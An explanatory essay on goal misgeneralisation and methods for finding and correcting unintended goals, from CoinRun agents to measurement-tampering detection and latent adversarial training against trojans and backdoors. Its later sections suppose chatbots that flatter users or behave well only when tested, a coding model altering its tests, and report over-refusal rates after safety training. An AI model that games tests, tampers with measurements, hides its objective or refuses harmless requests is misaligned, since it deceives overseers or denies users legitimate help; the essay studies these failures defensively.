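An agent can receive exactly the reward its designers intended and still learn the wrong goal, if pursuing that goal earns the same reward throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that gets stuck in the new setting has a different problem, usually a less dangerous one because it can't do much.

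### The agent that learned to go right

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only when it reaches a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

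Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the reward's position worked less well in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

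In another maze, the intended goal was ambiguous even to an observer. The training reward was a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape should matter. In the test, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

One agent can also contain two different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the position the critic rated highest. A developer who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to touch the wall.

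Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved its performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, this would be a problem for methods such as SHIFT, because they switch off unwanted features (here, moving right) and rely on the intended ones (here, the coin) being there already.

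### Learning two candidate goals

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent by learning more than one possible reward function. They used ACE, an early version of the method that trains two classifiers to disagree selectively.

1. Train an agent as usual on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, recording the first 50 steps in each but receiving no reward.
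3. Learn two reward functions that both fit the training levels but differ on the new ones. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other to reward getting the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each function and ask which one is correct.
5. Train the agent for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

They also trained a "prudent" agent that skipped the fourth step and pursued the average of the two functions.

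| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the function a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row gives the baseline, which is how often an agent picks up the coin just by passing it. Standard training added 3.6 points to that baseline, and the chosen reward function added 16.2. In one level, the corrected agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

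The corrected agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often an agent trained with the true reward on such levels would get the coin, so the remaining failures could come from the wrong goal or from the difficulty of the game. Unlike the standard agent, the corrected agent also practised on levels with moved coins, which may account for some of its advantage. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI, which owned the algorithm, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm works. Its claim that goal misgeneralisation is solvable goes well beyond its evidence, which is a test on one game with two candidate goals.

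### Searching for levels that expose a wrong goal

If a developer can generate new training levels, an algorithm can search for exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by measuring *regret*, the reward an agent misses in a level compared with the best possible agent:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

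Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $\theta$ is the level, and $V$ is the expected reward, scaled between 0 and 1. One algorithm searches for levels with high regret, while the agent trains to minimise its worst regret.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could end with this agent. A search for high-regret mazes would concentrate on those with the cheese elsewhere, where the same agent may lose nearly the whole reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within some tolerance of the best result on the regret objective also earns a reward within that tolerance of the best possible under any mixture of those levels. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than standard training, though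 it didn't always find the right goal.

Nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance, but the level generator must be able to produce levels that expose it, and the reward in those levels must be correct. A correct reward is hard to ensure when it comes from human ratings. A false answer that fools the raters gets a high reward, so a search for low-reward answers will miss it.

### When the measurements themselves may be faked

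People often can't observe the outcome they want, so they rely on measurements of it. A company may train a coding model by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of tests, and the model could then learn to alter the tests. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, define *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements so that a good outcome appears to have happened when it hasn't.

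The simplest dataset consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. Some lines of each program protect the diamond and others try to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's hardest item, its shiniest item and its printed description. In one example, a robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock remains, so the hardness check still passes. Earlier lines have changed the other two checks so that they always give the expected result. All three measurements therefore indicate a diamond after it has been stolen.

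A detector can learn from two sets of examples. In the *trusted* set, people understand what happened well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. In the *untrusted* set, some successes are real and others fake, with nothing to tell them apart. The shortcut ("all measurements are positive") and the intended feature ("the diamond is there") match perfectly in the trusted set, so this is another complete correlation.

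Just Train Twice doesn't apply directly here. The only label on a fake success is the false measurement, so a model that predicts "success" for it appears to be right, and the error set would contain no known fake successes to copy.

Roger and colleagues measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They built four datasets and compared several detection methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set.

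| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Methods that beat the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Three checks in the program | Four |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Three |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of a rewritten version | Two |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of test cases | None |

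The strongest method overall relies on signs of failed tampering. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty vault, somebody has probably interfered with a camera. The method trains a language model to predict the measurements, then trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to distinguish untrusted examples where the measurements conflict from trusted examples where they agree. The classifier may then recognise similar interference in cases where every measurement was faked.

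This depends on tampering that sometimes fails and leaves evidence. In the last two datasets, conflicting measurements are weak evidence of tampering because they can also arise by chance or from an ordinary bug in a program. Roger and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the poorer results on these datasets are due to weaknesses in the methods or to the datasets not resembling real tampering closely enough. For function correctness, they attribute the results mainly to the language model's difficulty in predicting both the test results and whether a program was correct. They didn't test any of the detectors against a system trained to evade them.

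### ACE's results on faked measurements

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the diamonds and the stories, using language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. They used the trusted set as source data and the untrusted set as target data. Neither method used the measurements in the untrusted set, so neither needed conflicting measurements as evidence of tampering. If the methods work, they could help when tampering leaves no trace in the measurements.

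The researchers assumed that tampering only ever makes a failure look like a success. When the two heads disagree, the one that outputs "no diamond" should therefore be the one that tracks the diamond. They built this into ACE's loss, so nobody had to choose between the heads in this task.

The method that looks for failed tampering still had the highest AUC, averaging 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories over eight runs. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored well above the simple baselines but below that method. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets, but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

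The result is promising for a method that used so much less information, but modest gaps between methods may not mean much if a rerun can add ten points to the same method. Roger and colleagues had measured only 0.95 and 0.86 for the leading method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in training the underlying models caused the higher figures in the rerun, and they warn against comparing the two sets. ACE also used a 10% bound on how often the two heads should disagree, which was close to the actual share of fake successes among the untrusted examples. A developer wouldn't know that share, and ACE does worse when the bound is far from it.

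### Training against failures without finding them

The methods above look for inputs that expose a failure. *Latent adversarial training* changes a model's internal activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this may make an unknown failure easier to trigger, because activations represent concepts more compactly than raw pixels or words do.

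The method divides a model into an early part $f$, which turns an input into activations, and a later part $h$, which turns activations into an answer. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each example, an algorithm finds the change $\delta_i$ in the activations, up to size $\epsilon$, that does most to make the answer wrong. Training then updates the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the answer right despite this change. Ordinary adversarial training does the same with changes to the input.

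Casper and colleagues tested this by planting *trojans*, hidden rules that make a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a certain trigger. They then trained the model further on data without the triggers and checked whether the trojans had weakened.

- **Images.** They planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier. When the trigger was a small patch added to the picture, the latent method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the trojan by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. When the trigger was a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. It was 68% for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on.
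- **Text classification.** The advantage was about 1%, both for trojans and for adversarial examples written by people.
- **Text generation.** With the seven-billion-parameter model Llama 2, the latent method removed trojans better on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training did better on another, although the trojans were the same.

The natural features are the closest of these to an ordinary shortcut, so the 1.5% is discouraging for correcting unknown behaviours. Some settings also strengthened the trojans in Llama 2, and a developer who didn't know about a trojan would have no direct way to notice this. Results depended on which layer the algorithm perturbed, and there was no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

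A small calculation suggests why the method can't be relied on to remove a shortcut. Suppose a classifier's activations contain a bird signal and a background signal. In training, each is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so the two always agree. The classifier's score for the correct class is the weighted sum of the two signals, and the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers it by $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. In the table, that length is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1.2.

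| What the classifier uses | Training image after the worst perturbation | Waterbird on land, no perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Bird only | −0.20 | +1.00 |
| Both equally | +0.21 | 0.00 |

A positive score means a correct answer. The training penalises a rule based on the bird exactly as much as one based on the background, and it favours a mixture of the two that gives no clear answer for a waterbird on land. It discourages reliance on any single signal but does not identify the right one.

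Later versions add some information about what the model should avoid. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) aims the perturbations at a particular kind of harmful response. Its experiments include backdoored language models, where the developer has only a vague idea of the bad response and doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary preference training strengthened the backdoor in one model, while the targeted method was much more successful at removing the backdoors in every case. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how such training affects a model's internal representation of refusal.

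*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) used training data that don't mention harmful requests. The researchers took 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained a model to disagree with the undesirable ones while perturbations pushed it to agree. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, this reduced the success of harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero, and scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. On Llama 3 8B, the earlier latent method did slightly better against some attacks.

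Part of the effect may be extra caution. The trained Qwen model refused 66% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 53% before training. That is still much better than the 99% refused after latent training on explicit harmful requests. The experiment shows that a correction can extend to behaviour outside its training data, but the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent and could measure it. They had no comparable test for a wrong goal that nobody had identified.

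### Exceptions in the training data

The methods so far rely mainly on four conditions, though no method needs all of them: the training data contain exceptions; the model learns the shortcut first; unlabelled cases exist where the two rules give different answers; and somebody can judge those cases. Whether these conditions hold for a capable language model depends on the fault, as two imagined chatbots can illustrate. The first has learned to flatter its users. The second behaves well whenever it is being tested, but would pursue some other goal when it isn't.

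The first chatbot's training data probably contain exceptions, since some raters will have marked down an answer that praised a bad idea. As with other preference data, it is hard in practice to separate those ratings from careless ones.

If the second chatbot treats all of its training as a test, it gives only good answers there, so the training data contain no exceptions and reweighting the answers changes nothing. Creating new exceptions, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do with mazes, helps only if the chatbot doesn't treat the new situations as tests too. They note that other assumptions are needed when no situation available before deployment can reveal the wrong goal.

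### A shortcut learned before the intended rule

In CoinRun, going right is easier to learn than finding the coin, so a method that turns an agent away from whatever it learned first would probably help. It is much less clear whether a language model learns honesty or flattery first. Before developers train it on ratings, it has already been trained on a lot of text about both. It may therefore represent both well, in which case the ratings only affect how much it uses each. Pretraining can even reverse the usual order, as it did for the network that relied on fur colour when trained from scratch but mostly on the animal after pretraining.

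The second chatbot might well learn its rules in the opposite order. "Behave well in tests and otherwise do something else" requires a model to represent what good behaviour is, detect tests and have another goal. By the compression argument, this rule is longer than "behave well", so a network should learn it more slowly. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the rule needs some extra pressure in training to arise. But if it did arise, the model could have learned good behaviour first, and a method that treats the first rule as the shortcut would then push the model away from good behaviour. The impossibility theorem implies that no selection rule that uses only inputs and labels can avoid this risk in every case.

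### Unlabelled cases where the rules differ

Disagreement methods don't need labelled exceptions, and for flattery, unlabelled ones are easy to find because any large collection of conversations will include users who are confidently wrong. One head could learn to agree with these users and another to correct them.

Test conversations won't show which rule the second chatbot follows, because both candidate rules give the same answers there. The mix rate is zero, and Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT do no better than chance at that rate. Records of real use might contain conversations that separate the two rules, but perhaps very few. Suppose ten in 10,000 do. ACE with a bound of 10% would train its heads to disagree on 1,000 conversations, though they should agree on at least 990 of these. The heads would probably end up disagreeing over some irrelevant difference, such as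 the topic of the conversation. A much lower bound would avoid this, but would leave very little to learn from.

In principle, latent adversarial training doesn't have to meet this condition, because it doesn't need an input that triggers the failure. Backdoored models are the nearest experimental equivalent of the second chatbot, since they behave normally on every input without the trigger, so the targeted method's success on them is relevant evidence. But researchers planted those backdoors deliberately, and a goal that a model acquired through ordinary training may be much more closely connected to its abilities.

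### People who can judge those cases

Anyone can tell whether a character in a game has picked up a coin. Roger and colleagues expect that people could also oversee many tasks done by much more capable systems, if the result is concrete, appears soon and can be measured without interference. In their example, an AI running a power plant might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. An overseer can check whether the generators are producing power without understanding how the AI runs the plant.

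They are less confident about work such as AI alignment research, where people may recognise a good solution only once it is complete. If two heads disagree about whether an unfinished proof strategy is promising, asking an overseer to choose may just reward the more persuasive answer. The assumption that worked for ACE, that tampering can only turn a failure into an apparent success, doesn't help either, because disagreement about a research plan has no direction known in advance.

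Asking another language model for its opinion may only move the problem to that model. Roger and colleagues point out that models learn from human text, where the answer to "is the diamond there?" is usually what people believed. When a system has information that people lack, its answer could reflect what people would believe rather than what is true.

This condition can hold even when the others fail. If the second chatbot deleted a company's records, people could easily judge whether that was acceptable, but the difficulty would have been finding the case before it happened.

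### Fewer judgements, and discovery without an error

Even when judgements are difficult, there is good reason for optimism. Asking people only about cases where candidate rules disagree can greatly reduce how many judgements they have to make. In one test, Lee and colleagues needed only one well-chosen label, and Armstrong and colleagues needed only one choice between two images. Suppose a difficult case takes a team of experts a week to resolve. No developer could have experts examine every answer in a training set that carefully, but almost any large developer could pay for a few investigations of that length. A week of expert work might also settle questions that an ordinary rater, with a few minutes for each answer, would get wrong.

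Investigators can also discover a problem without the model making a mistake. In the audit of a model with a hidden objective, one investigator found a relevant feature in the activations from a single harmless sentence. This is especially relevant to the second chatbot, which has to distinguish tests from other situations in order to behave differently in them. That distinction should appear in its activations during the tests, even though its answers are faultless, and developers can collect as many of those activations as they need.

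Developers could then switch off the feature that represents the situation as a test. Finding this feature isn't evidence of a fault by itself, because a capable model may recognise a test without acting differently. But if the chatbot's answers get worse with the feature off, developers have an example of the fault without having to wait for it to appear in real use. They can show it to a person or train against it.

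This argument assumes that the feature is in the dictionary, that somebody recognises it, and that switching it off leaves a model that otherwise works normally. On the last point, Casper and colleagues note that some internal states can't be produced by any real input. A bad answer after the feature is switched off might therefore show what the chatbot would do outside a test, or only what it does when part of it has been disabled. Repeating the experiment with unrelated features of similar strength would help to distinguish these two possibilities. A good answer is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have other ways to recognise a test.
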